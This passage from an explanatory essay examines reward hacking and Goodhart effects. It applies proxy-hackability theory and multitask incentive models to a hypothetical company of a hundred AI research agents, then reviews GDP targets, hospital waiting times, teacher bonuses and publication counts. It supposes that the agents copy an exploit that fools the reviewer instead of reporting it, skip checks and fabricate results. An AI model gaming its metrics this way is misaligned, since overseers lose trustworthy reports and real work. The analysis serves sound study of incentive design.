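Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the possible policies include all random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as V does or give them all the same score. One version of the argument compares a policy with mixtures of the best and worst policies. Suppose the policy is worth as much as a 60% chance of the best policy (and otherwise the worst) according to V, but only as much as a 40% chance according to G. A 50% chance is then better than this policy according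 to G but worse according to V, so G is hackable. G avoids every such case only if it agrees with V on all policies.

The problem remains even if we consider only policies that already score almost perfectly on the proxy, or allow only a little randomness. Language models sample their words at random, and training adjusts the probabilities by small amounts, so the theorem is at least suggestive for the hundred researchers. But it covers only environments with finitely many situations and actions, and rewards that depend on the current situation and action.

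But Skalse and colleagues found that when the policies come from a finite list, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from V and isn't constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies vary somewhat in how often they take each action in each situation. A company that only chooses among ten tested sets of prompts could therefore have an unhackable G in principle, but it would need to know a good deal about V to find one.

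Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only policies that G scores wrongly are ones that no training process would ever reach. In their example, a robot that learns to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the proxy would not reward it for doing so. A proxy can therefore be hackable without ever being hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical criterion and counts an optimised policy as reward hacking only if its true reward is lower than that of the policy it started from. The company's society would meet that criterion only if training on the count left it producing less valuable work than before.

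### When only one of two tasks is measured

A score can be accurate about the work it covers and still do damage if it leaves other work out. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) discusses teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Critics of such schemes argued that teachers would neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and writing so that they could teach the basic skills on the test.

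In their model, a worker divides time between two tasks and cares only about the total. The worker will work some hours without a bonus, divided as the employer asks, but needs a reward to work longer. Suppose a research agent behaves like this, dividing its hours between producing new findings, which the company counts, and checking colleagues' results, which the company doesn't count. Let V be the hours spent on findings multiplied by the hours spent on checking, since unchecked findings are useless and there is nothing to check without findings.

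| Reward | Hours on findings | Hours on checking | Measured output | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| For each finding | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Any reward for findings, however small, makes an hour spent on findings worth more to the agent than an hour spent checking. The agent then works longer and spends all its time on findings. Holmström and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, the best linear contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the employer can measure the other task well and the worker doesn't mind risk.

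Less extreme cases allow some reward. When the measured task has no measurement error, their formula for the best reward per hour becomes

reward = value of an hour on the measured task − crowding-out rate × value of an hour on the unmeasured task

If an extra hour spent on new findings is worth 10 and displaces half an hour of checking, and checking is worth 8 an hour, the best reward for findings is 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6. If it displaces a full hour of checking worth 12, the best reward is 10 − 12 = −2, so the company should discourage new findings. When one task makes the other easier, the crowding-out rate is negative and the best reward is higher than 10.

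Holmström and Milgrom note that the danger is particularly great when people divide their time between their own projects and a team's. It is hard to tell who contributed what to the team, so people shift their effort to their own projects, which are easier to measure. In a society of agents, this would mean less effort on shared tools, documentation and warnings about failed approaches.

A language model doesn't get tired, but its computing time is limited, so time spent checking is not available for other work. If attempts that skip the checks yield more accepted findings, training makes skipping more likely, even if the model never decides to neglect them. The equivalent of a fixed wage is to ask the agents for both kinds of work and not train them on the count of accepted findings. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another,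 with strong incentives only for the first. The company could therefore reward ninety agents for findings and leave ten as checkers whose reward doesn't depend on the count.

### What a population adds

Everything so far also applies to a single agent. One effect of using a hundred agents is that there are more candidates. If each agent submits ten methods, the company selects from 1,000 instead of 10, and the chance that a bug decides the winner in the earlier example rises from 1% to 63%, provided the candidates are independent. Copies of one model will probably submit similar methods, which makes the effective number of candidates smaller.

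Shared notes could spread an exploit once one agent has found it. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance per week of discovering a way to fool the reviewer. A single agent would take 1,000 weeks on average to find one, but among a hundred agents searching independently, the first discovery would take about ten. If the discoverer posts it on the message board, the other 99 can use it the following week. It is a conjecture that they would copy the trick instead of reporting it, but rewarding them for the count gives them a reason to copy it.

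Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes. If the company averages the judgements of k AI reviewers whose errors each have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With a hundred independent reviewers, the variance of their average error is 1% of σ², the variance for a single reviewer. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 55% with ten reviewers and 50.5% with a hundred, so the last 90 reduce it very little. The formula is exact, but the correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and a company would have to measure it for its own reviewers. A faulty argument that convinces a researcher will plausibly convince a reviewer that runs on the same weights, though this is a conjecture.

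A rise in the total can hide harm to one part of the society. Suppose ten teams produce 34 findings each, 340 in total. After a change in the rewards, nine teams produce 44 each and the tenth, which maintains the dataset that everyone uses, produces 4. The total is now 400, and a manager who looks only at G sees an improvement of 18%. This is a result of the arithmetic and requires no bad behaviour by anyone. Whether optimisation would tend to produce such trades is a conjecture, but an unweighted sum does not penalise a loss to one team when the others gain more.

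### How far a proxy can be pushed

A company still has reason to use its metrics. In the example with the bug, choosing the best of 100 candidates by G yields a V of 1.6, compared with 0 when choosing without G. Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that almost every proxy is hackable, but they also wrote that reward hacking had so far usually been avoidable in practice with some care.

A proxy can withstand more optimisation when large errors are rarer. In the same example, V is highest at around 150 candidates when the bug affects one submission in 1,000, and at close to 1,000 candidates when it affects one in 10,000. It also matters whether the agents stumble on errors or actively look for them, because a search can make a rare error common. A narrow set of possible actions helps, as does a score that covers most of the work that matters, because agents then have little unmeasured work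 to neglect.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, doubt that anyone can use this kind of reasoning to find a safe level. They argue that nobody can predict where a proxy will break down, because that would require a mathematical description of the gap between the proxy and the goal. They think it plausible that strong optimisation of general-purpose AI leads by default to the case where V falls as G rises, and conclude that there should be a principled limit on how far developers optimise such systems.

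The first part of the argument is convincing, because the best number of candidates in the example was easy to calculate only when the frequency of the bug was known. The claim about the default is weaker, because not knowing the shape of the error doesn't make the worst shape likely, and the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked fairly harmless. The company also doesn't need to find the breaking point in advance if it can raise the pressure gradually and have someone evaluate V independently for a sample of the winners. That works as long as the evaluation keeps up with the agents and they don't learn to fool it as well.

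## What happened when governments turned GDP and other measures into targets?

Governments have tied careers and pay to numbers such as a province's growth, a hospital's waiting times or a school's test scores. In several cases, researchers later compared the number with evidence that the people being rewarded could not easily alter. China's growth targets most resemble the company with its hundred researchers, because one collective number affects the careers of officials across the country.

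### How a growth target reaches a county

Each March, China's central government announces a target for that year's GDP growth. Provinces, cities, counties and townships also set annual targets, after negotiating with the level above them. *Taming Cycles* (Chang, Wang and Xiong, 2025) describes how lower levels of government set higher targets. If the central government aims for 6%, a province may announce 7%, and a city in that province may announce 8%. For 2023, when the national target was 5%, Hainan aimed for around 9.5%, Jiangxi for 7% and Hunan for 6.5%, according to *Discussion* (Yang, 2025). Before 2010, the average provincial target was about 2 percentage points above the national one, and the average city target was another 2 points higher. The gaps have narrowed since then.

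A high growth target helps a provincial leader's chances of promotion in two ways. Growth can fall short of the target and still satisfy the central government, and the target pushes cities in the province to do more. According to *Mayors' Promotion Incentives and Subnational-level GDP Manipulation in China* (Zeng and Zhou, 2023), "work achievements" made up more than 60% of an official's assessment under evaluation rules from 1993, and superiors generally measured those achievements by local GDP growth.

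Officials raise their targets quickly in a boom and lower them slowly in a slowdown. This hardly mattered while the economy was growing fast, because national growth exceeded its target by more than 2 percentage points in almost every year before 2008. From 2011 to 2019, growth was usually within half a point of the target. The first published figures for 2014 and 2015 were 0.1 points below target, and later revisions raised both to match it exactly.

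Few economies grow so smoothly for nine years. Officials may have falsified the figures or done whatever it took to produce the output.

### Two ways to meet a target

Suppose a city with a GDP of 100 billion yuan is 1 billion short of its target in October. Its leaders can tell the statistics bureau to add 1 billion of factory output that doesn't exist, or borrow the money and build a road to a district where nobody lives.

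The invented factory output makes the GDP figure false, but the road does not, because GDP values public works at roughly what they cost. The road is still nearly worthless to the residents, who also have to repay the debt. Among the hundred researchers, one agent might make up a table of results while another runs a real experiment that no engineer will use. Both would raise the count of accepted findings. An auditor who checks whether the reported work exists would catch the made-up table but not the useless experiment.

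### Evidence of false reporting

Officials can't edit satellite images, so economists often compare reported growth with the growth of light at night. Suppose a 10% increase in light goes with 3% more reported GDP in democracies but 4% more in autocracies. Either the autocracies' economies produce more for the same light, or their governments exaggerate. Martinez (2022) made this comparison for 184 countries between 1992 and 2013 in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* and estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. The Becker Friedman Institute gives the example of true growth of 2% being reported as 2.7%.

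Differences in economic structure and level of development did not explain the gap. It was also larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer checks. This supports Martinez's interpretation, because there is no reason to expect a technical fault in the satellite data to vary with political incentives. His estimate is an average over many countries, though, so it doesn't show how much any one of them exaggerates.

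Democracies can misreport GDP too. *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (2019) found that a GDP overstatement of about 1% tended to precede a 0.5% rise in voters' support for the government.

In *Juking the Stats?*, Wallace (2014) compared GDP figures within China with those for electricity production, which attract fewer headlines. He argued that officials are more likely to manipulate politically sensitive figures at politically sensitive times. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning admitted that the province had falsified its figures for 2011 to 2014, and leaders in Tianjin and Inner Mongolia made similar admissions a year later.

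Zeng and Zhou tested whether the prospect of promotion affects reported growth in Chinese cities. Mayors can normally be promoted until age 57 but not from 58, so those just below and just above the cutoff should differ in little except their prospects. In data on 892 mayors in 277 cities from 2003 to 2013, reported growth was 3.4 percentage points higher under mayors who could still be promoted. Night-time light, electricity use, the number of new firms and productivity showed no comparable jump. Zeng and Zhou attribute 2.5 to 3 percentage points of the reported growth to manipulation.

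They also found that a new mayor tended to report lower growth in the first year if the previous one had been eager for promotion, which makes sense if the successor inherits an inflated starting level. Mayors who reported higher growth were also more likely to win promotion, whatever the lights showed. The 3 points measure only the extra exaggeration that comes with the hope of promotion, and mayors over 57 may have exaggerated as well.

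After 2013 the Communist Party gave GDP less weight in promotions and gave more to the environment, debt and political loyalty. When Zeng and Zhou repeated their test for 2014 to 2018, the difference in reported growth had disappeared. Mayors had as much reason as before to impress their superiors, since 53% of those aged 57 won promotion and only 11% of those aged 58 did, but they had less reason to use GDP to do it.

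This is often the most quoted part of the study, but also the least certain. The estimate for the later years is −0.8 points with a standard error of 1.8, so anything between about −4.3 and +2.6 is compatible with it. The estimate for the earlier years is uncertain too, with a range from about 0.5 to 6.3. Another change happened at almost the same time, in 2012, when large firms began entering their figures directly into an online database of the National Bureau of Statistics instead of going through local officials. Zhang, Wang and Tang (2025), in *How can governments mitigate statistical data manipulation?*, found that this reform reduced manipulation of firms' data. Either change could explain why the gap between the mayors disappeared.

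False figures can do serious harm because governments act on them. Zeng and Zhou cite research on the Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1961, when ambitious officials exaggerated harvests, which contributed to an enormous death toll from famine. They also cite studies that found false reports of sulphur dioxide emissions in the regions with the toughest limits, and false reports of compliance with the one-child policy.

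### What inspectors changed

*Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation* (Nian, 2023) studied what happened when the central government made false reporting riskier. A county's statistics bureau calculates its GDP, but county leaders control the bureau's staff and budget. They can order it to make up numbers, ask firms to overstate their income, or count the output of branches outside the county.

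In 2009 the National Bureau of Statistics and other central authorities began a campaign against these practices. Local bureaus still calculated GDP, but in 40% of counties the national bureau already had survey teams that it appointed and paid itself, and these teams began checking the local figures and reporting violations to it. Punishments ranged from a warning to dismissal.

Nian compared 1,779 counties with and without such teams from 2005 to 2018. Adjusted for night-time light, reported growth in the counties with teams fell by 0.58 percentage points relative to the others after the campaign began, or about 5% of average reported growth. Most of the teams grew out of earlier ones that the government had placed in randomly selected counties in 1984. This random selection gives the study a better basis for a causal claim than most studies of false statistics have, and an estimate that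 relies on it is similar, at 0.49 points.

The lights contribute little to this result, however. In Nian's data, 10 points of extra growth in light go with only about 0.2 points of extra growth in reported GDP, so the estimate mainly reflects lower reported growth. A real slowdown is unlikely to explain this, because after the campaign bank lending rose in the inspected counties and more firms opened, particularly productive ones.

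Nian explains this with a model in which two leaders compete for promotion. For each of them,

reported growth = effort + manipulation + luck

Effort and manipulation both burden a leader, who can bear only so much in total. When detection becomes more likely, the leader manipulates less and puts more effort into real growth. County governments began to write more about attracting business and reforming markets in their annual reports, which fits this account. The campaign had less effect on leaders who cared most about promotion, because they had more to gain from cheating. It also had less effect in regions with weak institutions, where inspectors may collude with leaders.

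### Whether the national figure is wrong

The National Bureau of Statistics calculates national GDP from the surveys behind the provinces' reports, its own economic censuses, and records such as vehicle registrations, rather than simply adding up the provincial figures. False local figures therefore distort the national total only if the bureau doesn't correct them enough.

*A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Hsieh, Song and colleagues, 2019) examined that correction. From the mid-2000s, the provinces' GDP added up to about 5% more than national GDP. On the production side, the whole discrepancy came from industry. On the spending side, the provinces greatly overstated investment, while their consumption figures almost matched the national ones. Local governments had targets for growth and investment.

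Hsieh and colleagues used value-added tax revenue, which the tax authority records separately, to estimate how large the correction should have been. They concluded that the bureau's correction was about right until 2007 or 2008 and too small afterwards. They estimated that yearly growth from 2010 to 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points lower than the official figure, which would make the 2016 economy roughly a tenth smaller than reported. A second method, which predicted local GDP from night-time light, electricity use, rail freight and trade, also suggested that the correction was too small. Tax revenue can lag behind output for other reasons, such as exemptions or weak collection, so the agreement between the two methods is stronger evidence than either result alone.

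Other economists have found the official figures broadly accurate. *On the Reliability of Chinese Output Figures* (Fernald, Malkin and Spiegel, 2013) found no evidence that growth in 2012 was slower than China reported. *Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?* (2019) used trading partners' records of exports to China, which Chinese officials can't influence, and concluded that Chinese statistics had generally become more reliable.

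In *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?*, Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues (2025) at the US Federal Reserve built an alternative growth rate from industrial production, retail sales, property data, foreign trade records and other series. It matched official growth closely from 2020 to 2024, but not in the 2010s. It fell by 5 percentage points between early 2014 and early 2015 and then recovered, while official growth declined smoothly. The researchers assume that official GDP gets the long-run trend right and use the other series to correct the ups and downs around it. Their method can therefore show that the official figures are too smooth, but it would miss an exaggeration that stayed the same every year.

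Estimates of China's growth in 2025 still differ widely. The official figure was 5.0%, which matched the target. Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives* (2026) quotes a Bank of Finland institute that puts growth about 1 percentage point lower. Rhodium Group's *China's Economy Rightsizing 2025 Looking Ahead to 2026* (2025) gives 2.5% to 3.0%, with the largest disagreement over investment. In *What can we learn from China's provincial-level GDP targets?*, a commentary on the website of the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality, an economist thinks that recent growth isn't overstated, though a government website is not a neutral source. Fortune (2025) reports that China approved legislation in late 2024 to hold local governments accountable for statistical fraud.

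*Lost in Translation?* critically reviews economists' use of night-time light. The older satellites, which supplied the data for Martinez and for Zeng and Zhou's main results, weren't designed to measure economic activity. Their images blur light into neighbouring areas and can't distinguish bright city centres from very bright ones. Zeng and Zhou answered part of this criticism by testing whether light responds to known shocks. When a pollution rule lowered cities' reported growth by about 1.5 points, growth in light fell too. A real difference of 3 points between mayors should therefore have appeared in the light data, at least on average.

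### Growth that was real but worth little

Chang, Wang and Xiong doubt that false reporting alone could have kept Chinese growth so smooth for so long, because the central government also monitors local officials. They looked at what provinces and cities did when growth fell short of their targets.

A province that missed its target by 1 point increased infrastructure investment by about 0.4% of its GDP. After 2010, a city that missed by 1 point took on additional debt worth 0.76% of its GDP and sold more land. Cities keep projects ready for this purpose. China's accounting rules let them record part of a project's value during construction, so a subway they start in summer can help meet that year's target.

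*How China's GDP Targets Shape Its Economy*, a brief from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that the average city missed its growth targets by a total of 18.4 percentage points from 2011 to 2019. Multiplying this by 0.76, the points of debt associated with each point of shortfall, gives additional debt of 14% of GDP. This assumes that the whole association between missed targets and debt is causal, which is a strong assumption because a local slump could lead to both. For infrastructure, Chang and colleagues compared places with the same growth rate but different targets, which rules out some of this problem. They also regard the 14% as conservative because it leaves out cities that borrowed and met their targets.

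They then asked whether GDP growth was still correlated with other signs of prosperity. The table shows how much higher or lower each indicator was in places or years where local GDP growth was 1 unit higher, with standard errors in brackets. The unit is a percentage point in the first two rows and a standard deviation in the last.

| Indicator | 2002–2008 | 2011–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth of listed companies | 1.77 (0.75) | −0.07 (0.46) |
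| Growth in retail sales | 0.90 (0.39) | 0.06 (0.33) |
| Productivity | 0.16 (0.08) | 0.04 (0.09) |

All three relationships weakened to almost nothing, as one would expect if cities built things that few people needed. But the standard errors are large: the decline for company revenue is just over twice its standard error, and the declines for retail sales and productivity could be due to chance. False reporting would also weaken these relationships. The table can't distinguish it from wasteful spending, but the debt can, because lenders don't finance made-up output.

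Kenneth Rogoff (2025), in *Discussion of "Taming Cycles"*, found the case convincing and stressed that stimulus programmes had distorted growth even if nobody had over-reported it. Chang and colleagues suggest that the borrowing also took capital away from private firms that could have used it better, and encouraged cities to build too much housing.

This evidence also complicates the study of mayors. Zeng and Zhou ruled out a building boom because government spending was no higher under mayors who hoped for promotion. But cities finance much of their construction outside the regular budget, through land sales and special companies that borrow on their behalf. If the spending figures omit this construction, some of the 3 points may reflect real building that added little to light or electricity use.

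### English hospital waiting times

In the early 2000s, patients in England's National Health Service often waited more than a year for an operation. The government lowered the maximum wait in steps from 18 months to 6, and from 2001 it published a rating of every hospital trust, from no stars to three. Under this system, which critics called "targets and terror", a few key targets largely determined the rating, and a chief executive whose trust got no stars could lose their job.

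In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described how English hospitals gamed a government target for waiting times. Emergency departments had to discharge or admit nearly all patients within four hours of arrival. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside so that the four hours started later, or brought in extra staff for the week in which the government measured performance. Hospitals reported in 2004–05 that about 96% of patients spent less than four hours in emergency departments, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had.

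Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. About a third of the services had "corrected" some response times to less than eight minutes. At an eye hospital in Bristol, managers met the target for new patients without falsifying figures, by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. The hospital estimated that at least 25 patients lost some of their sight over two years as a result. The same problem occurs when research agents neglect to check one another's findings because only new findings are rewarded.

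Bevan and Hood also described two effects that involve no cheating. If the government bases next year's target on this year's result, a manager has a reason not to do too well. And if every hospital faces the same limit, one that already does better has no reason to improve and may let its performance slip. They noted that reported performance had improved greatly, but nobody could say how much of the improvement was real because the government hadn't audited the figures systematically.

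In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), Carol Propper and colleagues compared waiting times for operations in England and Scotland. Scotland had a very similar health service but controlled its own policy after 1999, and did not introduce England's combination of targets, published ratings and threats to managers' jobs. This created a natural experiment, in which people happen to face different policies almost as if a researcher had assigned them. Waiting times fell in England relative to Scotland. Propper and colleagues found no sign that English hospitals achieved this by neglecting less closely monitored care or by discharging patients in worse health.

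The two accounts are compatible. Most of Bevan and Hood's examples concern emergency departments, ambulances and follow-up visits, while Propper and colleagues studied waits for planned operations. A comparison of national averages would also miss serious harm to 25 patients at one hospital. The evidence from Scotland makes it hard to argue that the shorter waits were mostly an illusion, but it doesn't show that the targets hurt nobody.

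### Bonuses for groups of teachers

Governments and charities have also tested group rewards in randomised trials, which avoid most of the doubts about cause and effect in the Chinese and English evidence. The rewards were money or, in Kenya, prizes such as household goods for teachers whose pupils did well in exams.

Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman, in *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011), report on a trial in rural primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools each teacher received a bonus for the progress of his or her own pupils. In another 100 the teachers shared a bonus for the progress of the whole school, and 100 schools without bonuses served as a comparison. The rule was

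bonus in rupees = 500 × (average gain in test scores, in percentage points − 5)

A gain of 15 points earned 5,000 rupees, and a gain below 5 points earned nothing. The average bonus was about 3% of a year's salary. An outside foundation ran the tests.

After two years, pupils in the schools with bonuses scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in the comparison schools. The mathematics gain would move an average pupil ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. Scores also rose in science and social studies, for which teachers received no bonus, and on both routine questions and questions that tested understanding. The gains in mathematics and language therefore probably reflected real learning.

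Group and individual bonuses for teachers worked equally well in the first year, but individual bonuses worked better in the second. Muralidharan's *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (2012) found that individual bonuses stayed ahead over five years. Pupils who spent all five years of primary school under individual bonuses scored 0.54 standard deviations higher in mathematics, while the effects of group bonuses were smaller and not always distinguishable from zero. Sharing the bonus weakened its effect even though these schools had only about three teachers each, so each teacher should still have had considerable influence on it.

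The groups were much larger in New York. Roland Fryer's *Teacher Incentives and Student Achievement* (2013) describes a trial in more than 200 of the city's schools. A school that met its target received $3,000 for each teacher in the union, or $1,500 per teacher if it got three quarters of the way there. A committee in each school decided how to divide the money, and most committees split it about equally. Fryer found no improvement in test scores, attendance or graduation. If anything, achievement fell slightly, especially in larger schools.

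Holmström's result on teams predicts something like this, since one teacher among sixty can barely change the school's score. Sarena Goodman and Lesley Turner tested the idea on the same programme in *The Design of Teacher Incentive Pay and Educational Outcomes* (2013). They found small gains in small schools, where teachers had the least opportunity to rely on one another's work. This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, because small schools may differ from large ones in other ways.

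Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer's *Teacher Incentives* (2010) reports on a trial in 100 primary schools in Kenya. Teachers in half of them could win prizes worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary if their school did well in the district exams. The formula gave a low score to any pupil who missed the exam, so a school couldn't improve its average by keeping weak pupils at home. More pupils took the exam, and scores on it rose. But the same pupils did no better on other exams not tied to the prizes, and the gains faded after the programme ended. Teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but they held more sessions to prepare pupils for the exam.

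### Why some targets worked better

Whether the people being judged controlled the measurement only partly explains these results. Chinese county leaders controlled the bureau that calculated their counties' growth, and outside inspectors reduced the exaggeration. But teachers in Kenya didn't control the exams, and their pupils still improved only on those exams. English hospitals recorded their own waiting times, yet waits for operations fell.

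It seems to matter more how the honest way of improving the number compares with the alternatives. To shorten the wait for an operation, a hospital mainly had to operate on more people, and the health service's budget was growing fast enough to allow that. The target also measured something patients wanted for its own sake. An emergency department could meet its four-hour target with less effort by leaving patients in the ambulance. The managers and penalties were largely the same in both cases, but a shortcut was much easier to find in emergency care.

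The contrast between India and Kenya may have a similar explanation. In Kenya, extra practice for a familiar district exam raised scores without teaching pupils much else. The Indian tests included questions that pupils could answer only if they understood the material, so teachers had a reason to teach it. This explanation is plausible, but the trials did not test it, and the two countries' schools differed in many other ways.

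China's experience suggests that people can meet a target through real improvement at first and later turn to gaming it. When fast growth was easy, reported GDP tracked company revenue and retail sales. Once growth slowed, officials lowered their targets too little, and borrowing or exaggeration became the easier way to meet them. The company with its hundred researchers could have the same problem. In the first months, the agents may find plenty of real improvements, and the number of accepted findings would be a fair measure of their work. If those improvements run out and the company still expects 340 findings a week, splitting one discovery into four becomes more attractive than making another.

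The officials and hospital managers also had a fixed target to meet. A hospital that had met the six-month limit gained nothing by cutting its waits to five months. Bevan and Hood saw this as a weakness, but it also meant that the hospital had no further reason to cheat. An algorithm that maximises G has no such stopping point unless the designer caps the reward.

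## What happened when science was rewarded by counting?

Australia and China paid for every additional publication, without a cap. Italy set thresholds that candidates for professorships had to pass. In all three countries, researchers could influence the numbers directly, because they decide how many papers to write from their results and whose work to cite.

### The measures

The simplest measure of a researcher's output is the number of publications, which counts a paper that changes a field the same as one that nobody reads. Citation counts show how often later papers refer to the work. The h-index combines the two measures. It is the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Someone whose papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 4 citations has an h-index of 4, and would reach 5 with one more citation to each of the last two papers.

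A journal's impact factor is usually the average number of citations in one year to the articles it published in the previous two years. Committees often use it to judge a new paper, which hasn't had time to collect citations of its own. But the impact factor measures the journal, and the average can be far from the count for any of its papers. If a journal publishes ten papers, and one receives 91 citations and the others one each, the average is 10.

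Hiring committees and grant panels can weigh these numbers alongside other evidence, as a manager might with the company's Friday count, but a national funding formula converts them directly into money.

### Australia's payments per publication

From 1995, the formula that distributed part of Australian universities' research funding also counted their publications. In *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?*, Butler (2004) calculated that a journal article was worth A$761 to a university in 1996 and A$3,307 in 2002, whichever refereed journal it appeared in. A book counted as five articles. Butler's *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* reports that many universities passed the money on to the departments or even the individuals who had earned it.

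She sorted the journals in a large international index into four groups by how many citations their articles received, and tracked Australian universities' share of the articles in each group. The table shows how these shares changed before and after the government began collecting publication counts in 1993.

| Journals, by citations per article | 1981–85 to 1988–92 | 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
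| Top quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Bottom quarter | −4% | +100% |

Output grew fastest where an extra paper was presumably easiest to place. New universities accounted for less than a third of the additional output, and staff numbers grew no faster than before. The formula didn't cover hospitals, government agencies or the national research organisation CSIRO, and their output showed no similar turning point. This comparison is fairly convincing evidence that the payments increased the number of papers.

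It is less clear whether they lowered the quality. Butler's *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, the 2003 paper that made the case famous, reported that the country had fallen from sixth to tenth place among 11 rich countries in the citation impact of its papers. She concluded that universities had come to reward publication counts with little attention to quality. But the fall took place between 1988 and 1993, before the national formula counted any publications, so the formula can hardly have caused it. The gap to ninth place did keep widening afterwards.

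van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with longer time series and rejected her conclusion. They found that both Australia's share of the world's papers and their quality had increased, and that it was hard to find the decline even in a reconstruction of her data. If paying for output has any effect on quality, they wrote, it is a positive one. Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, was one of several researchers who responded to the dispute.

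Publishing more weak papers doesn't necessarily mean publishing fewer good ones. Suppose a country publishes 100 papers in good journals and 100 in weak ones, and the numbers rise to 128 and 200. It now has 28 more papers in good journals, but their share has fallen from 50% to 39%. Whether a minister should be pleased depends on whether they care about the total amount of good research or the average quality. Butler knew of this argument, and replied that the government had meant to reward quality but was rewarding quantity.

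That doesn't settle the dispute, because van den Besselaar and colleagues claim that average quality rose too. Their result is good evidence against a lasting decline, but weaker evidence that the payments improved anything. A longer series also includes more years in which other things changed, and we can't observe what would have happened in Australia without the formula. Checchi et al. (2019) reviewed earlier research on such funding systems and similarly found that output has generally increased, though it is hard to say how much of this the funding caused, and that there is no consensus about quality.

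One remedy is to pay more for better papers. Spain has paid salary bonuses since 1989, mainly for articles in roughly the top third of journals, and Butler cites research in which Spanish output rose well above its earlier trend. In her view, the policy achieved its aim of getting more papers into international journals. Norway also weights its publication counts by quality. According to one comparison, the Norwegian system performed better than the Australian one, but *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017) argues that the comparison's own evidence contradicts this.

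### Italy's thresholds and the rise in self-citation

Since 2012, anyone who wants to become an associate or full professor in Italy has first needed a national habilitation. In the sciences, this depends on three numbers: journal articles, citations and the h-index. According to *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, 2019), a candidate for full professor originally had to score above the median of current full professors on two of the three. A committee then judged those who passed. The citation figures included self-citations, so candidates just short of a threshold could reach it by citing their own papers.

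Researchers can also agree to cite one another, which a count of self-citations would miss. Baccini and colleagues therefore measured "inwardness", the percentage of citations to a country's papers that come from papers with at least one author in the same country. Italy's inwardness rose by 1.8 percentage points between 2000 and 2008, close to the average of 1.2 for the 11 large research countries they compared. It rose by 8.3 points from 2008 to 2016, against an average of 4.0, and reached 30.7%. Italy had the largest increase in 23 of 27 fields.

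The acceleration began around 2010, slightly before the new rules. Baccini and colleagues note that a researcher who starts to self-cite in 2012 will mostly cite papers from the preceding years, and the index records those citations under the year of the cited paper. They also considered two innocent explanations. More international collaboration raises inwardness, because a joint paper by Italian and French authors counts as domestic for both countries, but Italy's collaboration had not grown unusually. Italian researchers might also have turned to topics that mainly interest other Italians. No data rule this out, but the shift would have had to happen in nearly every field at once, only in Italy, and just as the rules changed.

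Inwardness doesn't distinguish self-citation from citation clubs or a real interest in colleagues' work, so studies of individual researchers matter more here. *The practice of self-citations* (Peroni, Ciancarini and colleagues, 2019) examined 35,673 articles by people who applied for the habilitation in 2012. Self-citation increased afterwards in 21 of 24 disciplines, markedly in 10. *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli, 2021) followed more than 15,000 professors and took account of how many papers each had available to cite, how many co-authors they had and how specialised they were. Self-citation rates rose by 9.5% on average. The size of the increase depended on how much a professor stood to gain from the accreditation, as one would expect if the incentive caused it.

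Abramo and colleagues found very few extreme cases, so most of the change came from many people citing themselves a little more. Abramo and colleagues caution that this need not be illegitimate. Someone who knows that citations will count may become more careful to credit their own earlier work. They also cite an estimate that each additional self-citation leads to about three more citations from other people after five years, so citing oneself can raise a researcher's count both directly and through other people's citations.

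D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019) criticized Baccini and colleagues in *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*. They used a list of about 100,000 of the world's most cited scientists and found no notable surge among the 2,303 Italians on it. But 2.1% of those Italians cited themselves more often than everyone else cited them, compared with 0.2% to 0.6% in five other countries. The result is more compatible with that of Baccini and colleagues than the title suggests, because scientists on the list are already far above the thresholds and have little reason to inflate their citation counts. D'Antuono and Ciavarella themselves recommend leaving self-citations out of future evaluations.

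They also credit the evaluations with an improvement. Italy had 11.5% more scientists on the list for 2017 than on the list for whole careers, while the other five countries had fewer. That is some reason not to treat the reform as a failure, though comparing two lists can't show that the evaluations caused the difference.

### China's cash bonuses

Around 1990, the physics department of Nanjing University began paying researchers $25 for each paper in an internationally indexed journal. Other universities copied the scheme. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) covers 168 such policies from 100 Chinese universities, which offered between $30 and $165,000 for a single paper. In 2016, a paper in *Nature* or *Science* earned its first author $43,783 on average, about five times a professor's average annual salary. Most policies based the amount on the journal's impact factor or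 a ranking derived from it.

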